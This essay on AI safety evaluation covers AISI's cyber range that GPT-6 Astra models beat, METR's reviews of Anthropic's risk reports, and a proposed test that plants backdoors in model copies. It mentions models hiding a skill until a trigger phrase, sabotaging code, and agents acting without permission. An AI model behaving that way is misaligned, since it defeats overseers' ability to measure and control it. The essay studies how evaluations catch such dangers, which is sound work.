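A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model tries to carry out a complete attack. It tests whether a model can combine many skills, which separate hacking exercises don't show. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built a series of harder ranges, described in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

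Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the Zero Energy cyber range took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra beat it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

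A dozen runs were enough to show that the models could do it. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of winning 12 times in a row. Twelve failures would not have shown that it couldn't do it, because a success rate of up to 22% would still have been plausible. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, AISI would have needed about 3,000 runs, all of them failures. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per run, those would have cost about $500,000. The median run took 15.4 hours, so fitting 3,000 into the four days AISI spent testing the model in November would have required about 480 copies of the network running at once.

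Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a mistake in the network's setup gave the models better access than AISI had intended, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The runs therefore don't show that the models could have completed the whole attack as designed. If GPT-5.6 Sol's runs had the same fault, its failure is slightly stronger evidence that it lacked the ability, because the test was easier than planned.

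AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, which is right for testing what they can do but does not show what a member of the public could get from them. No human defenders were watching the network, and it was smaller and simpler than those of most real organisations. Each of these differences makes it harder to judge how dangerous the models would be in practice. Even so, ability had clearly grown between GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, and its successors, which always did.

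The Zero Energy range was finished too late to rule anything out for the newest models. Had it been ready before GPT-5.6 Sol's release in June, it could have helped clear that model. Building it faster would have kept it useful for longer, but GPT-6 Astra would presumably still have beaten it. The range can still rank the models that beat it by comparing their time and cost. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429, nearly three times as long and more than twice as much as its successor.

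A suite with several levels of difficulty can include tasks that models can't yet solve. The testing company Irregular uses four levels in FrontierCyber, which sets tasks on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none at the "Elite" level. The model did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the designers' labels are evidently only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model. If the Elite level had ten challenges and the model tried each once, a true success rate of up to 26% would still be plausible despite the score of zero.

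A determined team may also get more out of a model than evaluators do. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its AI agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, Slater thinks today's tests measure only the most basic abilities and are "very far away" from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

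### From test scores to wider judgement

With so many tests saturated, METR has moved towards examining a developer's whole case for safety. It reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered the models the company had in mid-July.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, from October, assessed whether the models might cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It had much less confidence in the company's safeguards or alignment training. A broad review can therefore still depend on evidence that a model can't do certain things. Rule-out tests are meant to provide that evidence, but models keep passing them.

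METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated the speed-up described earlier at roughly twofold on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

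No benchmark suite could have produced that second figure. Test scores can show that models are improving faster, but not whether the cause is AI assistance, more computing power or more staff. METR had seen the company's data, so it was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. The result also contradicted the team's expectations, according to Mowshowitz, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain it.

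METR's estimate of the acceleration in research ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. That is too imprecise to show whether a safety rule applies if its threshold is a doubling of research speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra read her METR colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed.

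Another team could not easily repeat the work, because it would need another 11 weeks and the company's permission, and the models would have changed by then. METR also noted that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might reach a different answer from the same documents. If the two teams weighed the interviews differently, they might never find out which was right, whereas evaluators who get different scores on the same benchmark can usually trace the difference to a setting or a fault.

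Readers also lose much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, though METR could disclose the redactions and list much of what was missing. The public report from August had already shown how a summary can mislead. Anthropic wrote in it that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", which gave readers no idea how close the company was to that line. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

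Wider reviews don't always require so much secrecy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. With a few exceptions noted in the text, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. The report examined the risk of AI agents acting without permission inside the companies. Details of how a company speeds up its research are more valuable to competitors, so openness may be hardest to get when a review covers the risks of faster research.

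Judgement has not replaced benchmarks either. Because of the redactions, METR's public argument relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Interviews and internal data helped explain why the index's trend line had steepened, but the line could not have been drawn without the old benchmark scores.

### How to find out which design catches more dangers

Nobody has compared these approaches on dangers known in advance. Researchers could plant harmless substitutes by training one copy of a model to hide a particular skill until it sees a certain phrase and another to sabotage one kind of code, while leaving further copies unaltered. Separate teams would then examine the copies with a small suite, a broad suite, a suite with replaceable parts or a wider review, each with the same budget and ten working days. Researchers would compare the share of planted dangers each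 team found and its false alarms.

With about 40 altered copies per design, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a design that finds half of the planted dangers and one that finds 80% of them. Some of those dangers should be kinds that the suites' designers had not listed, because an experiment limited to known dangers would favour the designers with the longest list. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with new models, to see which suites still worked after a jump in ability.

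Real model releases can also provide evidence. Before running an expensive test such as a cyber range, evaluators could record a forecast based only on cheap tests. If these forecasts proved accurate over several generations of models, a small suite would be enough to decide when the expensive test is necessary. De Zoete's comment suggests that AISI's expectations for Zero Energy were wrong, but one case can't show how often such expectations are wrong.

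A developer could check whether wider judgement is repeatable by giving two independent teams the same confidential evidence and having each write down its conclusion before seeing the other's. Developers and evaluators could also keep a shared record of harmful incidents after release, noting whether a test for each one existed, whether it was working at the time and what the result was. If most of the missed dangers had no test, suites need to be broader. If the tests existed but were saturated or broken on release day, repairing them faster would have helped more than adding new ones.
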